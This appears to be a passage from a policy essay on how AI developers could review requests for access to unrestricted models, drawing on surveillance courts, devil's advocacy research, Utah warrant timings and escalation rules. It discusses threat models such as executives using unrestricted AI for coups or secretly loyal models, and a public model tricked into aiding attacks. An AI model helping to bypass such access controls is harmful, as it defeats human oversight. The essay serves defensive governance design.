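| One reviewer, who catches 60% | 4.0 |
| Both must approve, and they decide independently | 1.6 |
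| Both must approve, but the second copies the first | 4.0 |
| Both must approve, but each catches only 37% | 4.0 |
| An applicant whom one reviewer refuses may try the other | 6.4 |

The last arrangement is worse than having a single reviewer, and a company could adopt it by accident. If any colleague may approve a request for model weights, an engineer who is refused can ask somebody else. With a third colleague to ask, 7.8 of the ten bad requests would get through. The software should attach each refusal to the request and send any second attempt to a named person who can see the first reviewer's reasons. Similarly, British ministers can't try one commissioner after another until someone agrees.

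Two reviewers who read the same file will make some of the same mistakes, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose four bad requests get past the first reviewer, and three of them contain convincing lies that can't be detected from the file. If the second reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the fourth, 3.4 bad requests get through on average, compared with 1.6 if the reviewer had that chance of catching each of the four. The senior officials who signed the Carter Page application had this problem.

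Giving the reviewers different jobs therefore helps. One could check the applicant's identity, project and past access, while the other considers whether a safer model would be enough. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's. The Dutch committee combines judges with a technical expert, which has a similar advantage because its members are likely to notice different problems. However, they decide together and probably influence one another.

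A second reviewer also causes more wrong refusals. If each wrongly refuses 2% of the 990 good requests, one reviewer turns down about 20 and two turn down about 39. The extra refusals may be worth it when someone requests a copy of the weights, but probably not when they request two weeks' access to an old model on a secure machine. A developer could use a second reviewer only for sensitive requests.

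### When the applicant runs the company

Two independent reviewers are of little use if the chief executive can tell both of them to approve. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat, because they may already have permission to use unrestricted models or can demand it. It warns of coups that would rely on AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. A leader could also use such AI to make later models secretly loyal to them.

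In the past, someone attempting a coup would have needed many people to cooperate, and some of them would have refused or told others. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check by replacing those people. It therefore recommends that more than one person approve the use of unrestricted models, that different teams control different stages of development, and that several people review the code. It also suggests that developers could avoid training unrestricted models, though they would then lose a way to measure what their models can do without safeguards.

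Controlling access to existing models leaves a gap, as Forethought acknowledges. Technical staff retrain models all the time in ordinary research, and any of these runs could produce a version that ignores the original rules. An executive who is refused access to an unrestricted model might ask an engineer to make one. Requests to retrain a powerful model therefore need review too.

People who think a coup is far-fetched still have a reason to treat executives as applicants. A criminal who steals an executive's password or imitates their voice gets whatever the executive can demand. If everyone knows that even the chief executive needs a reviewer's approval, an urgent call from an impostor is less likely to work.

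There are reasonable arguments for letting executives overrule or bypass reviewers. The law and shareholders hold executives responsible for the company, and it seems unfair to blame them for results they had no power to change. A reviewer sees one request, while an executive may know that an important safety fix can't be released without it. Reviewers who are blamed for wrong approvals but not for delays may refuse too often. In an emergency, such as an attack that staff can reproduce only with an unrestricted model, an hour spent looking for a reviewer could make the damage worse. Forethought itself concedes that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risks.

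These arguments support giving executives authority over the rules, the budget and the number of reviewers. They support letting executives grant themselves access less strongly, since a chief executive rarely needs to use an unrestricted model personally. Nobody needs prior approval to close access in an emergency, so Anthropic's 90-minute response to the stolen contractor key would have been just as fast under a rule that nobody could grant access alone.

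A developer may still want to let an executive override a refusal in some circumstances. It should then count these overrides, because they reduce the catch rate without appearing in the reviewer's record. If the reviewer stops six of ten bad requests and executives then approve two of those six, the real catch rate is 40%, although the reviewer's record still shows 60%.

Each override should record the executive's name, the reviewer's objection, the reason for going ahead and an end date. The person who orders the override should not use the access themselves. As soon as the order goes in, software should also notify someone outside the executive's control, such as a board committee or an outside evaluator. The notice should be automatic because the executive can ask an employee to wait before sending it.

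Notifying the board achieves little if the chief executive controls it. Forethought recommends strong, independent boards and wants government officials, legislators and independent auditors to receive information about how companies use their most capable models. An outside body can ask why a company overrode its reviewer four times in a month without seeing the contents of a dangerous test.

The reviewer also needs protection. A company could appoint its chief reviewer for a fixed term, require the board's consent to dismiss them, and bar managers who submit requests from deciding the reviewer's pay. Forethought proposes secure channels for whistleblowers and protection from retaliation, which would help a reviewer who sees an executive bypass the procedure.

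Forethought accepts that a determined leader could try to abolish these safeguards, but argues that they become harder to remove once a company has established them and people understand the reasons for them. It also points out that a leader can't unilaterally remove government oversight. If a company writes its override rules into a contract with a government or a major customer, it would have to explain any change to someone outside the company.

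### Whether internal auditors can do the job

Many large companies already employ internal auditors, who are supposed to be independent of management. They check whether the company's controls work and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI developers could use them. The auditors could examine technical controls, such as who can reach unreleased models, and management decisions, such as whether executives followed the rules when they overrode a safeguard.

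The European code for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to set up something like this. Developers that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk controls are adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose employees or an outside firm to do the assessment.

Auditors employed by the company know its systems and can see secret material without sending it outside. But the public may see this as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it, and an auditor who recently helped design a control may be reluctant to criticise it. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs sensitive information to do the work properly and may go easy on a client that also buys its consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. That seems sensible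 for access reviews, where an employee could read the raw logs and an outside specialist could test the conclusions.

Auditors shouldn't approve the requests themselves, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. They would usually be too slow anyway, since even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks and the engineer's 14-day access would have ended a month earlier. A tidy procedure also doesn't prove that the controls work. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had written policies for handling security risks but failed to fix a known flaw before attackers used it in 2017.

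Auditors can find out whether the reviewer's refusals held. They could start with the machines' records of who used an unrestricted model, and match each session to an approval or an override. If the records show 12 sessions that no reviewer approved, but the board received only nine override notices, the auditors should ask who opened the other three.

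## Having someone argue against the request

A reviewer can be independent and well informed and still hear only one side. The applicant explains why the access is needed, and nobody has the job of arguing against it. Reviewers can look for weaknesses themselves, but then they have to both build the case against the request and judge that case fairly.

### What a one-sided hearing misses

Applicants have little reason to look for facts that would hurt their request. In the Carter Page case, the FBI's omissions went uncorrected through four applications because nobody outside the government's team was looking for them. An opponent who read only the applications would have missed them too.

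The rules can also be reasonably read in more than one way. If a developer allows unrestricted access only when "necessary for safety research", an applicant will say this covers anything useful to a safety team. A reviewer who hears no other reading may adopt this one without noticing there was a choice, and the next applicant will cite the decision.

No one appeals when the reviewer wrongly approves a request, either. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses 20 good requests a year and wrongly approves 4 bad ones, and that appeals correct half of the mistakes they examine. If only applicants can appeal, the wrong refusals fall to 10 and the wrong approvals stay at 4. The reviewer also learns that only refusals get overruled. The Dutch system has some of this imbalance, because ministers can appeal some refusals, while people under secret surveillance don't know there is an approval to appeal.

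### The FISA court's amici

For most of its history, the FISA court had no regular way to hear arguments against the government. After Edward Snowden leaked details of US surveillance in 2013, President Obama proposed that someone should challenge the government's position in court. Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the court to keep a list of at least five people who could serve as an *amicus curiae*, an outside lawyer or expert who assists the judges.

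The court must appoint an amicus when it thinks an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case. A 2024 law also requires the court to appoint one for every certification (a government request to run a whole surveillance programme) and every amendment to a certification, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay.

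In 2024 the court and its appeal court appointed an opponent seven times, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Only five people served, because the same person can be appointed more than once. At least four of the appointments seem to have been for certifications, which are not included in the 352 applications the court received that year. That would leave at most three appointments for those applications, or fewer than one in 100. In January 2025 the court appointed two of the five people again, also for certifications.

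In 2024 the judges never found that appointing an amicus would be inappropriate or too slow. They didn't need to, because in an ordinary case the duty to appoint one arises only if the judge first decides that the legal question is new or important. The Carter Page applications, which applied familiar law to a false account of the facts, had no amicus. The 2015 test concerns only the law. In 2020 the Senate voted to require an amicus in politically sensitive cases such as Page's, but the bill never became law.

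An amicus also depends on the court and the government for information. The court decides which documents are relevant to the amicus's work, and the government doesn't have to hand over anything legally privileged. If the judge approves a request over an amicus's objections, the amicus can't appeal, so any review of the approval depends on the same judge referring a legal question to the appeal court. Amici can also take part in an appeal the government starts, as they did in 2019 when it challenged a ruling on the FBI's searches.

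### The counternarcotics certification

In February 2025 the FISA court refused a new surveillance programme aimed at the drug trade, and in April it approved an amended version. Amici took part, so the case gives some idea of what they can achieve.

The programme fell under Section 702 of the surveillance statute, which covers foreigners abroad. The court authorises this surveillance within set limits for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. It doesn't approve each target. In April 2024 Congress had added the international production, distribution and financing of drugs such as opioids and cocaine to the statute's definition of foreign intelligence. The government then proposed Certification D, the first certification focused mainly on drugs.

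According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which the same judge issued on 18 March in a related case, the judge appointed amici for Certification D on 19 December 2024. Two lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, served as amici. The judge held a hearing on 13 February 2025 and ruled a week later.

The ruling depended on how the law defines foreign intelligence. Information about a foreigner counts if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against the drug trade, but information about an American must be "necessary to" that ability. An analyst who searches the collected messages for an American's name therefore needs a stronger reason than one who searches for a foreigner's.

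The judge accepted the government's broad reading of "relates to" for choosing foreign targets. But the rules for searching the messages did not mention the stricter test for Americans or explain how to apply it. The government argued that the rules implicitly included the test by relying on the statute's definition, and that its analysts knew the test well. The judge still found that the rules violated both the statute and the Constitution.

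Five months earlier, the same judge had approved rules that had the same gap for other certifications. But Certification D involved a different kind of target, because it let the government monitor minor figures in the drug trade who had no connection to a foreign government or terrorist group. The judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence, and that some of those would concern Americans. The vague wording had done little harm in the older programmes, but it could do much more under Certification D.

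The judge also objected to the rules for passing evidence to the police. The government had proposed extra conditions for sharing evidence of Americans' drug crimes, including a senior official's written finding that the case was serious, but these didn't apply to crimes involving the international trade in the drugs the certification covered.

The court said the government could fix both problems by writing the "necessary" test into the rules, with practical guidance for analysts, and by extending the extra conditions to crimes involving the covered drugs. According to ODNI (2025), the government amended the rules to address the court's comments and resubmitted the certification, which the court then approved. The programme kept its broad range of targets. It also kept the bar on the FBI using the material in its own investigations, but that was already in the original proposal, so it did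 not result from the court's review.

It is hard to tell how much the amici contributed to the improvement. The court described the missing test without crediting anyone with spotting it, and the point that defeated the first version may have come from the amici's brief, the hearing or the judge's own reading. In the related case, the amici referred back to their arguments about the "plain and ordinary meaning" of the new drug definition. They had probably wanted a narrower reading of which activities it covered, and if so they lost, because the judge sided with the government on that question.

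Jeffress and Mayo also served in the related case, which concerned the government's three existing certifications. In January the judge gave them specific questions. They replied on 11 February that the government's small revisions raised no legal problem and that the rules were constitutional under the court's earlier decisions. Nine days later the judge found the gap in Certification D. The three existing certifications had the same gap, and the schedule allowed both sides to file again on how the new ruling affected those certifications, but neither did. The judge considered the question anyway and left the rules unchanged because these programmes were less likely to collect irrelevant information about Americans.

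The judge may well have been right, but the amici had conceded the point before the ruling that made it doubtful. An opponent would have been especially useful in the weeks after that ruling.

There is better evidence of the amici's influence on travel vetting, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) searches its data for information about foreigners who want to enter the US. The government dropped an early version after the court raised constitutional concerns, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Amici briefed the court on a narrower version, which it approved, and ODNI reports that amici briefed it again in 2024 after the rules changed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, credits the amici with extra limits on disclosing information about Americans found in these searches. By early 2025, a senior official had to approve each disclosure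 in writing. The NSA reported that it had never made such a disclosure, so the limits had not yet stopped anything.

### Opponents in Sweden and Britain

Sweden's signals intelligence agency must get permission from a special Foreign Intelligence Court. A privacy representative normally attends every hearing, so the judge doesn't have to decide which cases need an opponent. The government appoints the representatives, who are current or former judges or lawyers. They speak for people's privacy in general, since the people under surveillance don't know about the hearing.

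British special advocates, by contrast, are lawyers with security clearance who examine secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of a person who may not see it. They do this in the closed part of the hearing, in cases such as deportations on national-security grounds, where the government wants to rely on that evidence.

| | FISA amicus | Swedish privacy representative | British special advocate |
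|---|---|---|---|
| When they take part | New or important legal questions, and certifications, with exceptions | Every hearing, unless the case is too urgent | Closed parts of a hearing |
| Whose side they take | None by law, though they often argue for privacy | People's privacy in general | The excluded person's |
| What they see | What the court considers relevant | The whole case file | The secret evidence |
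| Who can appeal | The government, or the judge by referring a question | Nobody | Usually either party, on a point of law |

In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated the privacy representative as one of the safeguards in the Swedish system. It still found that the system violated the right to privacy because of weaknesses elsewhere, including in how Sweden shared intelligence with other countries and handled complaints afterwards. The representatives' attendance at every hearing also doesn't show how hard they argue, and outsiders can hardly tell because the hearings are secret and nobody can appeal.

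Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they normally can't discuss the case with their client. If a secret report puts the client in a certain city on a certain day, the advocate can't ask where the client was. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that people held as terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. Many special advocates have criticised the closed hearings as unfair.

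An opponent in an AI access review would be more like the Swedish representative than a special advocate, because the people a misused model might harm are unknown. There would be no client who could supply an alibi, so the ban on talking to a client would not weaken the opponent's case. The useful facts are mostly inside the company, in access logs and in what the applicant's colleagues know. A developer can give the opponent those facts more easily than a government can let a special advocate talk to a suspect.

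### Assigned critics and real ones

Amici and privacy representatives argue because someone appointed them to. Psychologists have tested whether assigned disagreement works as well as real disagreement, usually by comparing real dissenters with devil's advocates, who are assigned to criticise what the group prefers.

For *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three had preferred the same option beforehand, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at what further information the groups wanted to read, because people tend to choose material that supports what they already think. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seems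 to explain much of the effect, since people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to read the case against it.

Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) got a similar result in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. They compared a real dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. In another experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

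An assigned critic is still better than none. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticised.

These experiments are only a rough guide to access reviews. The researchers measured outcomes such as which articles people chose and how many ideas they had, while a developer wants to know how many bad requests the reviewer catches. The groups had no applicant who might be lying. The dissenters were volunteers who had just been told to disagree, while an amicus is an experienced lawyer with three weeks, a secret file and a professional reputation. The experiments therefore don't show that amici are ineffective.

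People take criticism less seriously when they know the critic had to make it, and this finding probably does carry over. So an opponent should be free to concede, as Jeffress and Mayo did, because the reviewer learns more from an objection by someone who often agrees. The opponent should also look for people who really disagree. In the engineer's request for a misuse test, a colleague thought last year's test was good enough. That colleague knows the subject and believes the objection, but may not want to argue with a teammate in front of a reviewer, so the opponent can make the argument instead.

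### Delay, secrecy and ritual

Arguing against a request takes time. For the three existing certifications, the amici had three weeks to write their brief and the government had nine days to answer. The law gave the court 60 days from the government's submission to decide, and the court used all of them. An engineer who needs a model for two weeks in March can't wait that long. But those certifications covered entire surveillance programmes for a year, while an access request is a few pages long. An opponent could read the request and write a page of objections in two working days, while the reviewer is checking the facts anyway.

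Secrecy is a weaker objection to having an opponent than it seems. The FISA court has shown some of the government's most sensitive files to outside lawyers with security clearance, and Anthropic already gives six people from METR access similar to an employee's. The opponent needs to see only the request, not the model. For the misuse test, that means a project plan, some access records and 40 transcripts in which the public model mostly refused to answer. Adding a reader adds some risk of a leak, so a developer should rely on the same few vetted people rather than a different volunteer each time.

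A more serious danger is that the opposition becomes a ritual. If a developer appointed an opponent for all 1,000 requests, that person would be arguing against 990 good ones. They would soon copy the same three objections into every file, and the reviewer would stop reading them. The record would still look better than before, because each approval would mention an opponent.

A developer can check whether objections affect decisions by recording each one and what the reviewer did about it. If 40 objections in a row change nothing, the requests are excellent, the opponent is weak, or the reviewer isn't listening. Someone can find out which by reading a few of the files. An opponent who has never conceded anything is also a bad sign.

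AI models could criticise routine requests cheaply. A model can flag a missing end date or a stated purpose that doesn't need the newest system, and fatigue won't make it miss things by the 900th file. But it won't detect a convincing lie in the file unless it can also check the logs, and applicants can test their drafts on a similar model until the objections stop. Models are a useful extra check on routine requests, but a person should argue against the most important ones.

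### When the thousand requests need an opponent

The hypothetical developer could require a human opponent for three kinds of request.

- **New kinds of request.** The request combines an asset, a form of access and a type of applicant that no reviewer has approved before. The rule applies to the first three requests of each kind, because early decisions set the pattern for later ones.
- **The most dangerous assets.** The applicant could copy or retrain the weights of a leading model, or wants an exception to one of the developer's fixed rules.
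- **Requests from executives.** This includes requests from employees who are acting on an executive's instructions.

Software should apply these triggers using the developer's own records. The reviewer can add an opponent to any other case but can't remove one. The 2015 US law instead relies on judges to notice new questions, which they may miss after hearing only the government. The 2024 rule for certifications avoids this problem, because anyone can see whether a request is a certification.

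Suppose the developer gets 150 sensitive requests a year, eight of them bad, and the triggers cover 40 requests, including four of the bad ones. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of bad requests would miss 0.8 of those four on average. If the opponent exposes half of the bad requests the reviewer misses, the developer catches 0.4 more a year. At four hours per request, that takes 160 hours. Opposing all 150 requests would catch 0.8 more than review alone but take 600 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a good opponent may stop only one extra bad request every two or three years. That is worth 160 hours a year if the request would have let someone steal a leading model, but probably not if it was for two weeks of access to an old one.

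The opponent should be as independent as the reviewer, see everything the reviewer sees, and be able to question the applicant and the applicant's colleagues. They should choose their own arguments. The FISA court gives its amici questions to answer, which saves time but makes the amici less likely to raise a problem the judge hasn't thought of. If new facts arrive after the opponent has conceded a point, the reviewer should ask whether they still concede it.

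The reviewer must answer the opponent's objections in the written findings. If the reviewer approves the request, the opponent has one working day to send it to a second reviewer, and access stays closed until that person decides. Disputes over an executive's request go to a board committee instead. Applicants can appeal refusals in the same way. In the earlier example, the second review would cut the wrong approvals from four to two if the opponent recognised and escalated all four, though a real opponent would miss some.

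An opponent who escalated every case would become a second reviewer who could block requests by delaying them. The developer could allow, say, five escalations a year without question and ask for an explanation after that. It should not judge the opponent by how many escalations they win, since that would discourage them from raising doubtful cases.

The misuse test would need an opponent if it were the company's first test involving chemical weapons. The opponent might take up the colleague's objection and argue that the engineer should run only the 60 new questions on the newest model, since last year's test covered the other topics. The engineer could reply that the release committee needs to know how the new model does on all 200, because it may have improved on the old topics too. The opponent should concede that point, but could then ask why the team needs to keep 200 answers about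 chemical weapons after the committee has met. The engineer may not have a good answer to that.

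## Time, workload and urgent requests

Questioning an applicant, checking the logs and writing findings all take time. A reviewer with 40 files waiting may skip these steps and click "approve", and the record will look much the same as if they had done the work.

### Three minutes a warrant

The best evidence on how long reviewers take comes from Utah, where police officers apply for search warrants electronically. An officer fills in a template, and the judge on call gets an alert, opens the application and approves or denies it. The system records the time of each step to the second. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, *Harvard Law Review*, 2025) used these records to study 33,465 applications to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The researchers could also read the approved applications, but not the denied or withdrawn ones, because the state agencies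 don't keep those for long.

The median review took three minutes and three seconds. About one in ten took a minute or less, including the time to issue the warrant. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. Counting applications that officers withdrew before a decision lowers these rates to 90% and 97%.

Many warrants are simple, so the researchers checked whether these explained the short times. Excluding requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, which often differ only in names and places, raised the median for approvals from 2:50 to 3:11. Counting only first submissions raised it to 2:53. Removing applications that closely matched another one lowered it slightly.

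The researchers also found almost no correlation between an application's length and its review time (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The result was the same when they counted only the words setting out the facts. De Figueiredo told UConn Today that this suggested "a perfunctory reading" (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*).

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Some reviews lasted many hours, probably because a judge opened a file and left it, and the researchers excluded only times above 60 hours. A few very long times can hide a pattern in the rest. When the researchers controlled for factors such as the judge's background and the type of case, every 600 extra words added about a minute, which is roughly skimming speed.

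The median time isn't strong evidence of inadequate review either. The median approved application had 979 words, and the median length of the factual part was 465. At an ordinary adult's reading speed of about 238 words a minute, the whole application would take about four minutes to read and the facts about two. A judge who skipped the standard wording could therefore read the facts in the median time and have just under a minute left to think and issue the warrant.

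The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 applications within a minute, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, and these were about as long as the others. The researchers read 40 of them. In one case a judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The application contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that authorized seizing "a rose gold iPhone" but didn't say whose phone it was.

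The researchers also read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found several with thin evidence. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two people, but didn't explain what the DNA would show. The researchers don't say how many of the 231 should have been rejected, so we can't calculate a rate of wrong approvals from their sample.

Within one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80%. Maximo Langer, reviewing the study for the online legal journal Jotwell, was persuaded that judges who approve everything aren't taking the job seriously enough, since most of their colleagues find that at least 4% or 5% of applications fall short. Part of the difference may come from the police, because some officers told the researchers they held back requests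 until a more favourable judge came on duty.

### What the clock can't measure

The Utah judiciary disputes the study, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary said that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had not made the corrections it suggested. Its own data showed judges spent an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

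Reviews can have an average of 12 minutes and a median of three, for example if nine take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93. The researchers' own average was about nine minutes. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) reported a similar gap in earlier figures. The average was eight minutes, but judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three.

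A better objection is that a software fault may have made some reviews look shorter than they were. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this, but said their data probably wouldn't show it.

Court officials also told The Salt Lake Tribune that defence lawyers can challenge a bad warrant later. Such challenges are rare, and people whose homes the police search without finding anything never get a trial at which to make one. The courts' statement that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019) was therefore weak reassurance.

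Nobody knows how long a warrant review should take, as de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge. The recorded time also includes any breaks the judge takes, and it doesn't account for what the judge already knew about the case. It can show that a reviewer did *not* read a file, but not that they did. Someone who approves the engineer's request for an unrestricted model in 60 seconds can't have read the 40 transcripts attached to it, but someone who takes two hours may have spent that time on something else.

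A minimum review time would therefore achieve little, because a reviewer could open the file and wait. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that judges look at data on their own reviews. The judges they spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on reviews. An AI developer could send its reviewers their own review times every month and ask about approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

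### Why bad requests are easy to miss

Extra time helps only if reviewers are still looking for problems. The hypothetical developer gets about four requests every working day but only ten bad ones a year. If four people share the work, each sees a bad request about once every five months.

Psychologists have found that people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these rates and lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

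Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe report adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

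The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An access reviewer may have a similar problem, because the ten bad requests could involve ten different tricks, each of which might turn up only once every few years.

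*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true effect may be smaller than the combined result, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

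Reading an application also differs from searching a picture because a reviewer can ask questions, look things up and come back the next day. When bad requests are rare, reviewers may even become stricter. In some experiments, people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the right answer after every search. Access reviewers rarely learn that they approved a bad request, so they might start refusing requests that are merely unusual. But they do hear from honest applicants whom they wrongly refused, which could have the opposite effect. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

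The rarity of bad requests causes problems even for a reviewer whose standards never change. Suppose a warning sign, such as a recently created email address, appears in 80% of bad requests and 5% of good ones. In a year with 10 bad requests and about 1,000 good ones, it would appear in eight of the bad and about 50 of the good, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be false. After a dozen false alarms, most people would check the next warning less carefully.

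Researchers have struggled to find a remedy. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that neither forcing people to wait before answering nor filming them solved the problem. Experiments with a second searcher gave mixed results. Becker and colleagues had more success when they added searches with known targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and the added searches helped them find more of the real targets. But a later experiment showed that this worked mainly for targets that resembled the added ones. The method may also be no better than simpler ones, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more effective than having two people screen for cancer.

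### How many hours the reviews take

A developer can work out roughly how much reviewing time it needs. For 1,000 requests a year, the options might look like this.

| Time per request | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Three minutes for every request, about the median in Utah | 50 |
| 45 minutes for every request | 750 |
| Ten minutes for each of 900 routine requests, and three hours for each of 100 sensitive ones | 450 |

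The third option takes 300 hours less than spending 45 minutes on every request, and gives each sensitive request four times as long. In three hours a reviewer can look up the project, read the transcripts, phone a colleague of the applicant and write the findings. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the total of 450 hours is a little over a quarter of one job. Under the earlier sorting rule, which classified 150 requests as sensitive, the total would be about 590 hours, plus 160 for the person who argues against the most important requests.

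Reviewers should catch more bad requests with the extra hours. Suppose seven of the ten bad requests are in the sensitive tier, with the same catch rates as before (80% for a careful reading and 20% for a quick check). Reviewers would catch about six bad requests a year under the third option, compared with two if they spent three minutes on each request. The developer would spend about 95 extra hours for each additional bad request caught, which is worthwhile if the request would have led to stolen weights.

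Reviewers can be overloaded in some weeks even if their annual workload is manageable. If 40 sensitive requests arrive in the fortnight before a model's release, reviewing them takes 120 hours, but one reviewer has only about 80. Without help, the reviewer must keep applicants waiting or shorten each review from three hours to two. Utah's judges face the same pressure, because they also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions in the weeks when they review search warrants. Before a busy period, a developer should train a few extra reviewers from teams that aren't waiting for the access.

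A convenient form may also lead to more requests. In Utah, applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that easier applications and the growing amount of digital evidence both contributed.

### What happens at the deadline

Applicants need to know when they will get an answer, but a deadline puts pressure on the reviewer. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite research on a list that US federal courts use to encourage judges to finish old cases. One study found that judges decided faster as the deadline approached and seemed to make more mistakes. Another confirmed that judges sped up but found mixed evidence on mistakes.

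The developer also needs a rule for requests that are still undecided at the deadline. Suppose there are 50, and three of them should be refused. If the developer approves them all by default, it makes three wrong approvals, and an attacker could exploit the rule by sending a complicated request in the busiest week. If it refuses them all, it makes 47 wrong refusals, and a reviewer can turn down an awkward request by ignoring it.

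Escalation means that someone more senior must decide, and access stays closed until they do. The US government uses it for export licences, which companies need to sell certain sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department receives the application and consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which often disagree about the risk. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, set out steps for settling these disputes within 90 days.

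| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Commerce sends the application to the other departments | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| If they disagree, the Commerce official who chairs a working-level committee decides | 14 |
| A department that objects can appeal | 5 |
| A committee of assistant secretaries votes | 11 |
| A department that objects can appeal again | 5 |
| A board of cabinet members votes | 11 |
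| A department that still objects can appeal to the President | 5 |

If a department makes no recommendation within 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection, so it can't block an application by ignoring it. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, which makes it harder for a department to drag out a dispute over something trivial. It could also stop a good objection, if a junior expert spots a real danger but the boss doesn't want a fight. The review can take longer than 90 days because the clock stops for some tasks, such as checking the foreign buyer.

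An AI developer could use a shorter version, with perhaps five working days for the first reviewer, two more for a head reviewer and another two for a board committee. The developer should not copy the rule that silence means no objection, because an overworld safety reviewer could let a dangerous request through by doing nothing. It should also limit how many cases reach the committee at once, because executives who receive 50 files together will probably read them no more carefully than the fastest judges in Utah.

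Waiting can do less harm if applicants have safer access in the meantime. Some security firms already use Anthropic's lower tier while they wait for the higher one, and the engineer could start on last year's model once a reviewer has approved that part of the request.

### Emergency access

Sometimes nine working days is far too long. For example, a developer's staff might discover at 2 a.m. that criminals have tricked its public model into helping attack hospitals. The staff would need an unrestricted model to work out how the attack works and stop it.

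People with urgent requests should first call a reviewer on duty. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that Utah judges usually try to respond within half an hour, and that he used a ringtone like an air-raid siren during his on-call week. Utah introduced its electronic warrant system after the state's highest court accepted a blood test taken without a warrant. The court reasoned that the alcohol could have disappeared before an officer got a judge's signature in person, and the faster system gave police less reason to act without a judge's approval.

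When even half an hour is too long, the US surveillance statute offers a model. The Attorney General, or one of a few other senior officials, can authorise emergency surveillance without waiting for the FISA court if they find that there isn't time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The government must tell a judge when the surveillance is authorised and apply for an order within seven days. It has to prove the same things as it would without the emergency, but the judge decides later.

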